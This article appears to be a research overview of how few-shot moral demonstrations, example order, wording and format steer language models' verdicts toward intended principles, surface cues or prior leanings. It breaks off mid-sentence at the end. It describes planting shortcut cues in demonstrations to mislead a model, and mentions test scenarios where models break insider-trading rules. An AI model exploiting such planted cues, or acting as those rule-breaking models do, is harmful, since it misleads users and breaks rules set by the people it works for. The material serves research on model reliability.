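# Do language models learn the intended principle or surface cues from a few moral examples?

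## Why a few moral examples fit many different rules

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The text a user gives it to continue is called the prompt. A few-shot prompt contains several worked cases with their answers, called demonstrations, followed by a new case for the model to answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, gives a sample few-shot prompt with three product reviews labeled Positive, Neutral and Negative. The model then has to label the next review in the same way.

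In-context learning is the change in a model's answers caused by demonstrations in its prompt. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes it as adaptation to a task "without any parameter updates". The parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns a text into a prediction. Fine-tuning, which OpenAI contrasts with few-shot prompting, changes these numbers, but a prompt does not. The demonstrations therefore affect the model only while they are in the prompt, and any leanings left by training still influence its answer to the new case.

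Suppose a user wants a model to weigh honesty against kindness as she does. She may find it easier to judge cases than to state her view as a rule, so she shows the model some cases with her verdicts. She hopes to convey a value trade-off, meaning how much of one value she would give up for a given amount of another when the two conflict. The rule or priority she has in mind is the intended principle.

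### Three verdicts for honesty

Her prompt has three demonstrations, each with two options.

- A colleague asks how her talk went. It ran long and bored the room. Option 1: tell her it was great. Option 2: inform her that the talk exceeded its time and that attention declined.
- A friend asks whether his short story is ready for a magazine. It isn't. Option 1: say it's a cracker, send it off. Option 2: advise him that the manuscript requires substantial revision.
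- A neighbour asks whether he sang in tune at a party. He didn't. Option 1: tell him he nailed it. Option 2: state that his intonation was inaccurate throughout.

The user chooses Option 2 every time. At least four rules yield all three of her verdicts:

- Truth outranks comfort.
- Truth wins only when the hurt is brief.
- Choose the more formal option.
- Choose the option listed second.

She meant "truth outranks comfort". The rule about brief hurt is also a moral rule, but a narrower one. Formality and position are surface cues, features that accompany the verdicts but give no moral reason for them. Other rules fit too, such as "choose the option without praise".

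A new case can distinguish some of these rules from others. Suppose a widow asks whether her husband suffered before he died. He did, and the knowledge would stay with her for years. Option 1 is to assure her that the deceased experienced no discomfort. Option 2 is to tell her yeah, he had a rough time. Here the honest option is the casual one, and it is still second. A single choice between two options can divide the four rules into at most two groups, so separating them all takes another case. Suppose a cousin asks whether his new haircut suits him, and it doesn't. Option 1 is to tell him nope, not really. Option 2 is to convey to him that the style is most becoming.

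| Rule | The three demonstrations | The widow's question | The haircut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth outranks comfort | truth | truth | truth |
| Truth wins only when the hurt is brief | truth | comfort | truth |
| Choose the more formal option | truth | comfort | comfort |
| Choose the option listed second | truth | truth | comfort |

A separating case is one where the intended principle and a surface cue lead to opposite verdicts. A case can separate the principle from one cue but not from another. The widow's question separates truth from formality but not from position, while the haircut case separates truth from both.

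Even a model that ignored style and position would learn little from these demonstrations about the trade-off between truth and comfort. Suppose each case is scored from 0 to 10 for how much the truth matters and how much it hurts, and the user tells the truth whenever its importance, multiplied by some rate *r*, exceeds the hurt. If the talk scores 6 for importance and 3 for hurt, the story 5 and 4, and the singing 2 and 1, her verdicts require *r* to be above 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. Together they show only that *r* is above 0.8. It could be 1, 50 or infinite, and an infinite rate is what "truth outranks comfort" means if she allows no exceptions. Verdicts that all favor truth set a lower limit on *r* but no upper limit, which would require a case where she lets comfort win.

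Examples can be just as ambiguous in tasks unrelated to morals. Tong and colleagues give the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", which fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so Washington and New York are both reasonable answers. With Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul, only the largest city fits. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) includes deliberately ambiguous examples such as "let: let", which could be forming the past tense or copying, and "menu: menu", which could be translating into French or copying.

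In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) attributed the problem partly to limited space in the prompt, which then held perhaps 16 examples, too few to specify most tasks. Some models can now handle up to a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) at once, according to OpenAI's guide. But adding examples helps only if the new ones exclude unintended rules that fit the old ones.

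### What more examples can and cannot do

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Take two of the rules, the value rule V ("truth outranks comfort") and the cue rule C ("choose the more formal option"). Before any demonstration, a learner gives each of them a prior probability. After demonstrations d₁ to dₙ, and provided that each verdict depends only on the rule and the case, the odds between them are

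P(V | d₁…dₙ) / P(C | d₁…dₙ) = P(V) / P(C) × P(d₁ | V) / P(d₁ | C) × … × P(dₙ | V) / P(dₙ | C).

Each factor after the first is the probability of a verdict under one rule divided by its probability under the other. In the user's three cases, both rules predict each verdict equally well, so these factors all equal 1 and the odds after the demonstrations are the same as the odds before them. Demonstrations are called confounded when, as here, the intended principle and a surface cue predict every verdict equally well.

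If a learner starts with a probability of 0.3 for the value rule and 0.7 for the cue rule, those probabilities are the same after 5 confounded demonstrations and after 40, because both rules fit the demonstrations equally well.

In the haircut case, the verdict is that the cousin should hear the truth. To allow for slips, we assume that each rule predicts verdicts correctly 90% of the time. The verdict then has a probability of 0.9 under the value rule and 0.1 under the cue rule, a ratio of 9. The odds for the value rule become 27 to 7, and its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.79. A second separating case with a verdict for truth multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 243 to 7, which is a probability of 0.97. Adding 38 confounded cases to these two would not change the result.

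How quickly the learner becomes confident in the value depends on the prior and the noise. A learner who initially gave the value a probability of only 0.05 would raise it to 0.32 after one separating case and 0.81 after two. If the rules predicted verdicts correctly only 60% of the time, each separating case would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 9, and a learner who began at 0.3 would need eleven such cases to pass 0.97.

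Confounded demonstrations still provide some evidence. The user's three cases count heavily against "spare people's feelings" and "choose the option listed first", because both rules get every verdict wrong. The rules that fit the cases gain the probability that these two lose, in proportion to the probability each already had. So with more than two candidates, the value rule may well become more probable, but its probability relative to the formality rule does not change.

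But this argument takes the cases as given and looks only at the verdicts. A learner could also draw evidence from the choice of cases. Someone teaching "choose the option listed second" could have used questions about train times, so it is some evidence for a rule about truth that all three cases set truth against comfort. The model Tong and colleagues use allows for this, since each task has its own distribution of inputs as well as its own answers. The inference is reasonable when a person chose the cases in order to teach, but much weaker when they come from a log of someone's past decisions. It also does little to distinguish "truth outranks comfort" from "truth wins only when the hurt is brief", because a teacher of either rule could easily have chosen these three cases.

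Tong and colleagues also prove that the probability of every wrong task shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, even under a misleading instruction, as long as the instruction misleads in the same way throughout. The proof assumes that any two tasks differ in the data they make probable, a condition they call identifiability. Fully confounded demonstrations, drawn from cases that both rules make equally likely, violate this assumption. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which proposed that a model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples, has a comparable condition. Its guarantee holds when each example carries enough signal about the concept, but a confounded example carries no signal about whether the rule is V or C.

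Tong and colleagues found something close to this in real models, on a task without moral content. They gave Qwen-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model, pairs of countries and sports and asked it for the sport of a further country. In one condition the pairs fitted several rules; in the other, each sport was distinctive enough of its country to point to a single rule. With 2, 4 and 8 ambiguous pairs, the model answered correctly in 27%, 27% and 20% of cases. With pairs that pointed to a single rule, it reached 42%, 54% and 60%. More ambiguous pairs did help on a second task, matching companies with people, where a smaller Qwen model improved from 74% to 82% as the number of pairs rose from 2 to 8. Each pool also held only ten pairs, so quirks of those pairs may explain part of the difference between the conditions. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, deliberately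 made their examples ambiguous by tying values to style, and found that 40 examples worked no better than a handful.

In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic tells developers to vary their examples enough that its model Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". The derivation shows that this works only if the variation breaks the link between the cue and the verdict. Varying only the subject is not enough. The examples were about a talk, a story and a song, but in all three the honest option was the formal one and came second.

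All of this describes an ideal learner, and a language model may not behave like one. The evidence is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that, across five model families, larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more coherently. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented world of eight protein classes and asked them to update their probabilities after each experimental result. The prompt included the prior probabilities and described how every experiment behaved. When the models answered without first working through intermediate steps, all five ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculator did. With this reasoning switched on, the best of them matched the calculator.

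That result applies only partly to moral examples. Filbry and colleagues gave the model the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods. The user with her three cases provides none of these, so even a model that does the arithmetic perfectly needs another source for its candidate rules and for probabilities such as 0.3 and 0.7. In practice these come from training, and nobody inspects them in advance.

### Three things that can happen

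An experimenter who shows a model some judged cases should expect it to follow the intended principle, follow a surface cue, or keep its prior preference, meaning the verdict it would have given, or the rule it favoured, before it saw any demonstrations. Si and colleagues found this last outcome with GPT-3 models in January 2023. One model, which had extra training in following instructions, kept sorting reviews by whether they were positive or negative even when half of the demonstrations showed that the correct label depended on punctuation.

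A correct verdict on a familiar case cannot tell these outcomes apart. Suppose that the user tests her prompt with a student who asks whether her essay is any good, and again puts the honest option second and in formal language. A model that has learned her priority chooses it. So does a model that has latched on to formality, and so does one that ignored the demonstrations and leans towards candour anyway. She could run a hundred such tests, score 100%, and know nothing about which of the three she has. (A model that leaned towards comfort and kept to it would at least give itself away by failing.)

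The haircut does better, since it exposes the cues, but by itself it cannot distinguish a model that learned to put truth first from one that always did. For that she needs to know what the model does without her verdicts, or with the opposite ones. Suppose that she shows the same three cases again with every verdict reversed, so that comfort wins each time, and that the model's own leaning is towards candour:

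| What the model does | Familiar case, verdicts for truth | Haircut, verdicts for truth | Haircut, verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended principle | truth | truth | comfort |
| Follows formality or position | truth | comfort | truth |
| Keeps its prior preference | truth | truth | truth |

The familiar case gives the same answer in every row, while the two haircut columns together give each row a different pattern. Real models are less consistent and may follow a cue in some cases and a value in others, so a proper test needs many cases and should report the share that fits each rule instead of a single verdict. The table also omits the rule "truth wins only when the hurt is brief". A model that learned this rule from the demonstrations would have learned a moral principle, but not the user's. The haircut cases would not reveal the difference. Detecting it would take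 a case like the widow's question, which involves a kind of hurt absent from the demonstrations.

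## How example order, wording and format change moral verdicts

An ideal Bayesian learner would judge a fourth case the same way regardless of the order of the user's three cases, because the order of the factors in Bayes' rule does not affect their product. Language models often judge it differently when the order changes.

### The order of the demonstrations

The classic evidence comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave it few-shot prompts for tasks such as sorting reviews by sentiment. Reordering the examples could by itself change its accuracy by tens of percentage points, according to the summary in *Order Matters* (2025). Zhao and colleagues attributed such swings to GPT-3's tendency to favour the answer that occurs most often in the prompt (majority-label bias) and answers near the prompt's end (recency bias).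 (*Order Matters* instead attributes them to early examples, which does not fit the recency finding.) Lu and colleagues (2022) compared different orders of the same examples on sentiment and news classification. Depending on the order, performance ranged from near chance to close to the best results known at the time.

Both tendencies would affect the user's prompt. All three of her verdicts are "Option 2", so that answer is both the most frequent and the most recent. A model with either bias would lean towards it in her next case without weighing truth against anything. She could add a fourth demonstration and list the honest option first in two of the four. That would remove the majority, but recency would still favour Option 2 if the verdicts ran 1, 1, 2, 2, and Option 1 if they ran 2, 2, 1, 1. Since some verdict has to come last, the best she can do is run the prompt in several orders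 (four demonstrations have 24) and check whether the verdict on the new case stays the same.

How much order matters also depends on the examples. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) scored sets of three demonstrations in all six possible orders. On two of its tasks, the sets chosen by the paper's own method, which favors variety, had the highest median score and the smallest spread between orders. The same analysis suggests, however, that too much variety early in selection may make results less stable. The position of the demonstrations in the prompt may also matter. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) studies this separately by moving the whole block to different parts of the prompt while keeping its internal order fixed.

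None of this work is about morals. Few researchers, if any, have shuffled the order of moral examples, so we don't know how often the user would get the opposite verdict if she just moved the singing neighbour to the top of her list.

### What demonstrations do to moral consistency

*Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts moral demonstrations in the prompt and measures how stable the answers are, but it varies the order of the options, not the order of the examples. It uses 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action is clearly better in 687 of them, and the other 680 are dilemmas. In one scenario, you have promised to keep a friend's secret, but you find that the secret could harm innocent people and must choose whether to reveal it.

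They asked each question again after a swap and counted how often the model chose the same action. There were three kinds of swap:

- The texts of the two options change places, and the letters A and B stay where they are.
- The letters change places, and the texts stay.
- Each whole line moves, with its letter and its text together.

A model that judges the actions themselves picks the same one however the options are rearranged. A model that always takes the first line picks the same action only when the letters alone are swapped, and one that always answers B does so only when whole lines are swapped, letters included. The following figures come from the dilemmas with no demonstrations in the prompt.

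| Model | Same action after texts swap | After letters swap | After whole lines swap | What it mostly follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% | position |
| Llama-2-13b | 18.7% | 10.7% | 90.0% | letter |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.9% | 51.3% | 73.2% | a mixture |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.3% | content |

Llama-2-13b had a consistency score of 10.7%, well below the 50% expected from random choice, because it tended to choose B regardless of the text beside it. Across all twelve models in the study, consistency averaged 60.7% in the dilemmas and 84.8% in the clear cases. Larger size did not reliably help, since Llama-2-70b did about as badly as Llama-2-13b.

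Zhou and colleagues report results with examples in the prompt for only one of the twelve models, GPT-3.5-turbo. When the options were lettered A and B, examples raised its average consistency from 53.9% to 78.9% in the dilemmas and from 78.3% to 97.7% in the clear cases. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering, helped less, raising consistency in the dilemmas to 59.4%. When the options had no letters, examples still helped, but chain-of-thought prompting lowered consistency in the clear cases from 96.9% to 91.3%.

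So examples can make moral verdicts more consistent. But the score rises whenever the model picks the same action twice, whichever action that is. Examples that only taught GPT-3.5-turbo to choose the more cautious action would raise it just as well as examples that conveyed a value. The paper also doesn't report the number or order of its examples, or compare different sets of them.

### One dilemma, many phrasings

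A larger group of studies gives the model no examples and changes only the question. These studies measure how easily a verdict changes, and they provide only indirect evidence about what a model would learn from examples.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran an earlier study that had put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, and the model has to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". The earlier study had concluded that models share many human preferences, such as saving the larger number. Oh and Demberg found that when its dilemmas set a larger group against a smaller one, sparing the larger group was Case 1 three times as often as Case 2. The same was true of sparing pets over humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear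 to prefer saving larger groups and to prefer pets to humans.

Oh and Demberg balanced the materials and tried again. One small model, a version of OLMo, chose Case 2 in 99% of 50,000 dilemmas. Larger models showed more of a pattern, so they tested four open-weight models on the balanced dilemmas in sixteen formats. These were eight versions of the prompt, each used once with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" and once with "(A)" and "(B)". Some versions reversed the options, while others only changed the punctuation between the parts of the prompt or turned the final instruction into a question.

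The largest of the four models, Llama-3.1-70B, changed its answer in 20% of dilemmas when only the labels changed to (A) and (B), and in 11% when two vertical bars separated the parts of the prompt. It gave the same answer in all sixteen formats in 12.6% of dilemmas, compared with between 0% and 1.3% for the three smaller models.

The all-sixteen figure is a strict measure. If each of the fifteen alternative formats independently changed one answer in ten, only 21% of the dilemmas would keep the same answer across all sixteen. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so the same prompt could produce different answers on different runs. A fair comparison would need the rate at which a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, which Oh and Demberg's table of changed answers does not include.

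*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides that baseline. The study used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame. Another model then rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict.

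| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same prompt) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added line of self-criticism, self-defense or outside opinion | 10.8% |
| A retelling without the forum's language, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| The same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| The explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
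| No instructions and no answer categories | 55.0% |

The retellings changed verdicts more than the models' ordinary inconsistency would explain, but trivial edits did not. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the retellings changes in point of view, but even the first-person retellings changed 21.3% of verdicts, although the original posts were already in the first person. Those versions dropped the forum's idiom and ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of its usual question. Part of the effect may therefore come from the conventions of the forum, where most verdicts favor the narrator, rather than from point of view.

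The added lines are different because some of them are evidence. For example, a reader learns something about the narrator from "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way." Others are harder to defend as reasons. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three of the four blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question.

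Moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's on a sample of 100 posts, even though the move adds no information about the conflict. The 55% figure for prompts without instructions is less reliable. Another model had to sort the free-form answers into categories, and two people who sorted a sample of such answers agreed on only 66% of them. A fifth of the answers contained no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering, and changing the instructions still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

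Changing the verb in a moral question can change a model's answer. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, used the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of 100 trials when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and in 99% when asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

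The difference is mostly not a reversal, because GPT-4o said no to the first question in only 17% of trials. In another 69% it refused or gave no clear answer, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training that reacts to a request for advice. But the word "should" cannot be the whole explanation, because a version that changed only the opening of the prompt, describing the scenario instead of naming it, got a yes every time. The two questions also differ in meaning, since someone can consistently hold that pulling the lever is permissible but not obligatory.

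Himmelreich also found by accident that the answers varied by date. He had asked the same version of GPT-4o the "should" question nine days earlier, and the rate of yes answers was then 30%. He suspects that OpenAI changed its filtering or other software around the model. If a user tests two phrasings on different days, a difference in the answers may therefore come from the date rather than the wording.

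### Order effects in people

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that human moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and that it is unsettled whether the effects are larger in models.

In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) gave 50 people five variants of the trolley problem, one at a time. For each variant, they rated on a scale from 1 to 6 whether a railway employee should sacrifice one person to save three. Half started with the most acceptable action, throwing a switch, and finished with the least acceptable, pushing a person off a bridge. The other half saw the variants in the opposite order.

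Throwing the switch got an average rating of 4.08 when people judged it first and 2.68 when they judged it last. The share who disagreed with it rose from 32% to 68%, so the majority verdict reversed. Pushing the person got 2.16 in both orders. A separate group of students, who each judged only one variant, rated the switch at 4.45 and the push at 1.95. Starting with the push therefore lowered later ratings, while starting with the switch left ratings close to those of the separate group.

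This effect is more like that of demonstrations than that of swapping A and B, because earlier cases change the verdict on a later one. But the participants had judged the earlier cases themselves, whereas a model given a few-shot prompt reads someone else's verdicts. Also, participants who rated the switch case first had seen no other case, so the experiment compares judgment with and without earlier cases as much as it compares two orders of the same cases.

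Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that the effect may come from a principle. Someone who condemns the push may look for a justification, settle on "You must not kill an innocent person", and apply it to every later variant. Of the twenty people who rejected the push at the start, only three had changed their minds by the time they reached the switch. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, and Wiegmann and colleagues also consider whether the strong emotion aroused by the push carries over. If the first explanation is right, the push influenced these people's verdict on the switch by leading them to adopt a principle.

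### What a flipped verdict proves

If a verdict flips more often after an irrelevant change than when nothing changes, the cue has some influence. Oh and Demberg go further and take the low consistency to suggest that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. But their own results are more mixed. On dilemmas that depended on a single factor, Llama-3.1-70B was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans over pets. If a model only followed labels, we would not expect it to be more consistent on some values than on others once the options were balanced.

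A principle and a surface cue can both affect a model's verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores the honest option and chooses it when the score is above zero. The score is the sum of the model's prior leaning towards honesty, the effect of the principle it learned from the demonstrations, and 3 points added or subtracted depending on a cue such as formality.

| Model and case | Score when the cue favors truth | Score when the cue favors comfort | Result |
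|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the principle, clear case (0 + 5 ± 3) | 8 | 2 | truth both times |
| Learned the principle, close case (0 + 2 ± 3) | 5 | −1 | verdict flips |
| Learned nothing, leans towards truth (6 + 0 ± 3) | 9 | 3 | truth both times |

The model that learned the principle flips in the close case, while the model that learned nothing never flips. If real models combine influences in something like this way, their verdicts should flip mostly in close cases, and they do. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the rewritings changed 54% of verdicts that blamed no one, but only 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Zhou and colleagues also found more flips in dilemmas than in clear cases. This pattern doesn't show that the models were applying a principle, because a prior preference that is strong in clear cases and weak in close ones would also produce it.

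Stable verdicts are just as ambiguous as unstable ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) repeatedly altered a published scenario that tests whether a model will engage in insider trading. In four models, renaming the company's staff and tools had a weak to moderate effect on how often the model broke the rules, while changing the wording and sentence structure had a strong effect. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rules in 27,000 altered trials. The paper suggests that these three models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or may have learned in training to recognize this scenario and refuse. On a smaller scale, GPT-4o never said yes to pushing the person in any of Himmelreich's four versions of the bridge case. None of those versions contained demonstrations, so its consistency can only have come from what it had already learned.

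Some changes to a scenario should alter the verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to scenarios in which a model could break a moral rule. Most of the resulting shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. Many principles call for breaking a promise if doing so would prevent serious harm. Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the principle the user has in mind, so she has to settle on the principle before counting changed verdicts as errors.

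Wiegmann and colleagues propose three conditions for treating an unstable intuition as flawed, which also work for models. The change that shifts the intuition must be morally irrelevant, it must reverse verdicts rather than just weaken them, and it must be of a kind that occurs outside the laboratory. Moving instructions to the system prompt meets all three, since developers make that choice every day. Switching between "should" and "permissible" doesn't meet the first, because the difference is morally relevant.

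The usual precaution against cues is to present every case both ways round, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* does with each pair of situations. In the invented example, averaging the two scores cancels the 3 points for the cue but leaves the prior leaning of 6, so a model that learned nothing from the demonstrations would still appear to favour honesty strongly. Reversing the verdicts in the demonstrations, as in the haircut test, would reveal that it had learned nothing, because its scores would stay at 9 and 3.

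## Which feature a model picks when two fit the examples

Balancing the positions of the options stops a model from scoring well by position alone. But the user's demonstrations could still fit two rules, such as "truth outranks comfort" and "choose the more formal option", and a model that learns from them has to favour one. Si and colleagues measured which feature two versions of GPT-3 favoured on ordinary language tasks, and Ashkinaze and colleagues later applied the same design to moral values.

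### Two features, one set of labels

In one version of the experiment, the prompt contained eight positive film reviews labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled 0. The labels could therefore stand for sentiment or topic, and the digits themselves didn't indicate which.

The model then labeled 1,200 separating cases, such as positive reviews of restaurants. For each feature, Si and colleagues calculated

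accuracy on a feature = separating cases where the model's label matches the feature / all separating cases.

With only two labels, the two accuracies add up to 100%. A result near 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that guesses or always answers 1 would also score about 50%. Si and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations, corrected for any overall bias towards one label, and averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations.

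They compared davinci, the basic GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-002, which had extra training in following instructions. Besides classifying reviews, the models had to decide whether a comment is toxic, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no. The table gives the share of separating cases in which each model followed the first feature of the pair.

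| Pair of features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment or topic (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment or genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment or shared words | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Answer to the question or its question word | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Toxicity or religion mentioned | 51.4% | 42.0% |

Neither model consistently favoured meaning or surface cues. Davinci almost never sorted reviews by punctuation, but it sorted sentence pairs by genre nearly nine times out of ten. For the sentence pairs, the instruction-trained model leaned towards entailment instead. Si and colleagues suggest this may be because its instruction training had included similar tasks.

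Toxicity is the closest of these tasks to a moral judgment, and neither model had a clear preference on it. But the score depends on ability as well as preference. When half of the demonstrations showed that the label depended on toxicity, text-davinci-002 still followed toxicity in only 57.5% of cases on average. The model may have been basing its labels on toxicity but failing to recognize it. When half of the demonstrations showed that the label depended on religion, it followed religion in 78.2% of cases.

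### How far the prompt can shift the choice

Si and colleagues then tried four ways to steer the models towards a chosen feature: replacing eight of the 16 demonstrations with separating cases, using meaningful label words instead of digits, adding an instruction that stated the rule, and following each demonstration with a one-line explanation. The results below are for text-davinci-002 on reviews, where the model initially had a strong preference for sentiment. Each figure is the share of separating cases in which the model followed the alternative feature.

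| Alternative feature | No help | Eight separating cases | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

Topic was easy to teach by any of these methods, but punctuation was not. Eight separating cases would have persuaded an ideal learner unless it gave the punctuation rule a minute prior probability. Another possible reason is that the model had trouble detecting the feature. Si and colleagues suspect this for shared words, and it would help to explain why the model mostly failed to sort by punctuation even when the instruction told it to. (The label words for punctuation were "other" and "period", which are not much of a hint.)

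Averaged over all four tasks, explanations moved text-davinci-002 the most towards the alternative feature, from 30.5% to 64.3%. Label words and instructions brought it to about 55%, and separating cases to 52%. For davinci, separating cases increased the choice of the alternative feature by 18.6 points, while instructions reduced it by 2.4 points. The best way to convey a rule therefore depended on both the rule and how the model had been trained.

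### Planting a cue on purpose

Despite the preference for sentiment over punctuation, models can rely on meaningless cues, as Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. In their main prompts, which had four demonstrations, they added a word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every demonstration with one particular label, such as positive. They then added the same text to negative test reviews, so that a model relying on it would call them positive.

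Two checks support their reading of the results. Adding the cue only to the demonstrations, or only to the test reviews, usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The large drops came when the cue was in both. The table shows these drops averaged over four datasets (three of reviews and one of offensive language) for OPT, a family of open-weight models.

| Model | Points lost with the added word | Points lost with the added sentence |
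|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. Within this family, the evidence is mostly one result, the 13-billion-parameter model's response to the added word. The sentence hurt performance about equally at every size, and on product reviews it hurt the largest model least. In a separate task of extracting film directors' names, the larger OPT models also lost less performance than the smaller ones. However, Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, cite several other studies in which larger models relied more on shortcuts.

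Even infrequent or subtle cues lowered accuracy. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a cue planted in one of them lowered accuracy more than a cue planted in four. Writing the demonstrations for one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also lowered accuracy, so a difference in formality like the one in the user's prompt could plausibly have an effect. Tang and colleagues could often locate a planted word by masking the prompt's words one at a time and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. A user could do the same with her own demonstrations if she can see the model's probabilities.

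### Why both results can hold

Si and colleagues report which feature a model follows, while Tang and colleagues report how much the cue lowers accuracy. On one set of film reviews, the added sentence cut OPT-13B's accuracy from 96% to 62%, so the model still followed sentiment in most cases where the cue and sentiment pointed to different labels. On product reviews, the accuracy of the three smaller OPT models fell to between 31% and 40%, so they followed the cue more often than sentiment.

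The cues also differed. Punctuation and length vary in ordinary text, whereas "This is a shortcut." is conspicuous and recurs word for word, just before the label. Language models contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. Induction heads could link the sentence directly to the word "positive". But the exclamation marks in Si and colleagues' reviews also came just before the label, and GPT-3 didn't use them, so closeness to the label can't be enough to make a model use a cue. Tang and colleagues also used fewer demonstrations and smaller models, and the damage shrank as they added demonstrations. Because the two studies differed in so many ways, they can't show which difference mattered most.

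Song and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from demonstrations. That ability would help them learn both the user's principle and a cue that happens to go with it. A larger model could therefore strongly prefer meaning on familiar tasks and still pick up a planted sentence more quickly than a smaller one.

### When the model ignores the examples

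A model can also fail by relying too little on the verdicts. Song and colleagues distinguish "acquired" shortcuts, which a model picks up from the demonstrations, from "instinctive" ones, which are preferences it already had. The best-known evidence for instinctive shortcuts comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which took prompts with 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and six models, including GPT-3, each with two scoring methods, performance generally fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

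With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so prompts with random labels still contained many correct examples. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. It and the other models mostly learned the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format from the demonstrations. Min and colleagues infer that a model may recognize a task it learned in training and ignore the one that the labels define.

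The result has exceptions. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points, and Min and colleagues note later work in which reversed labels substantially lowered performance. The result is also compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding. A planted sentence that always accompanies the same label supports a rival rule, while random labels support none, so a model given random labels loses little by falling back on what it already knows.

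Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, showed that the subject matter of demonstrations can influence a model separately from their labels. They tested GPT-J on an article about video games, for which the correct label was "technology". With no demonstrations, it predicted "world". They then tried two sets of demonstrations with the same labels in the same order. GPT-J predicted "business" with the set that mostly sounded like business news and "sports" with the set that mostly sounded like sports news.

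Their remedy estimates this pull and divides it out. For each demonstration, they remove its label and have the model predict one from the remaining demonstrations, once with the text intact and once with its words shuffled. The corrected score for a label y is

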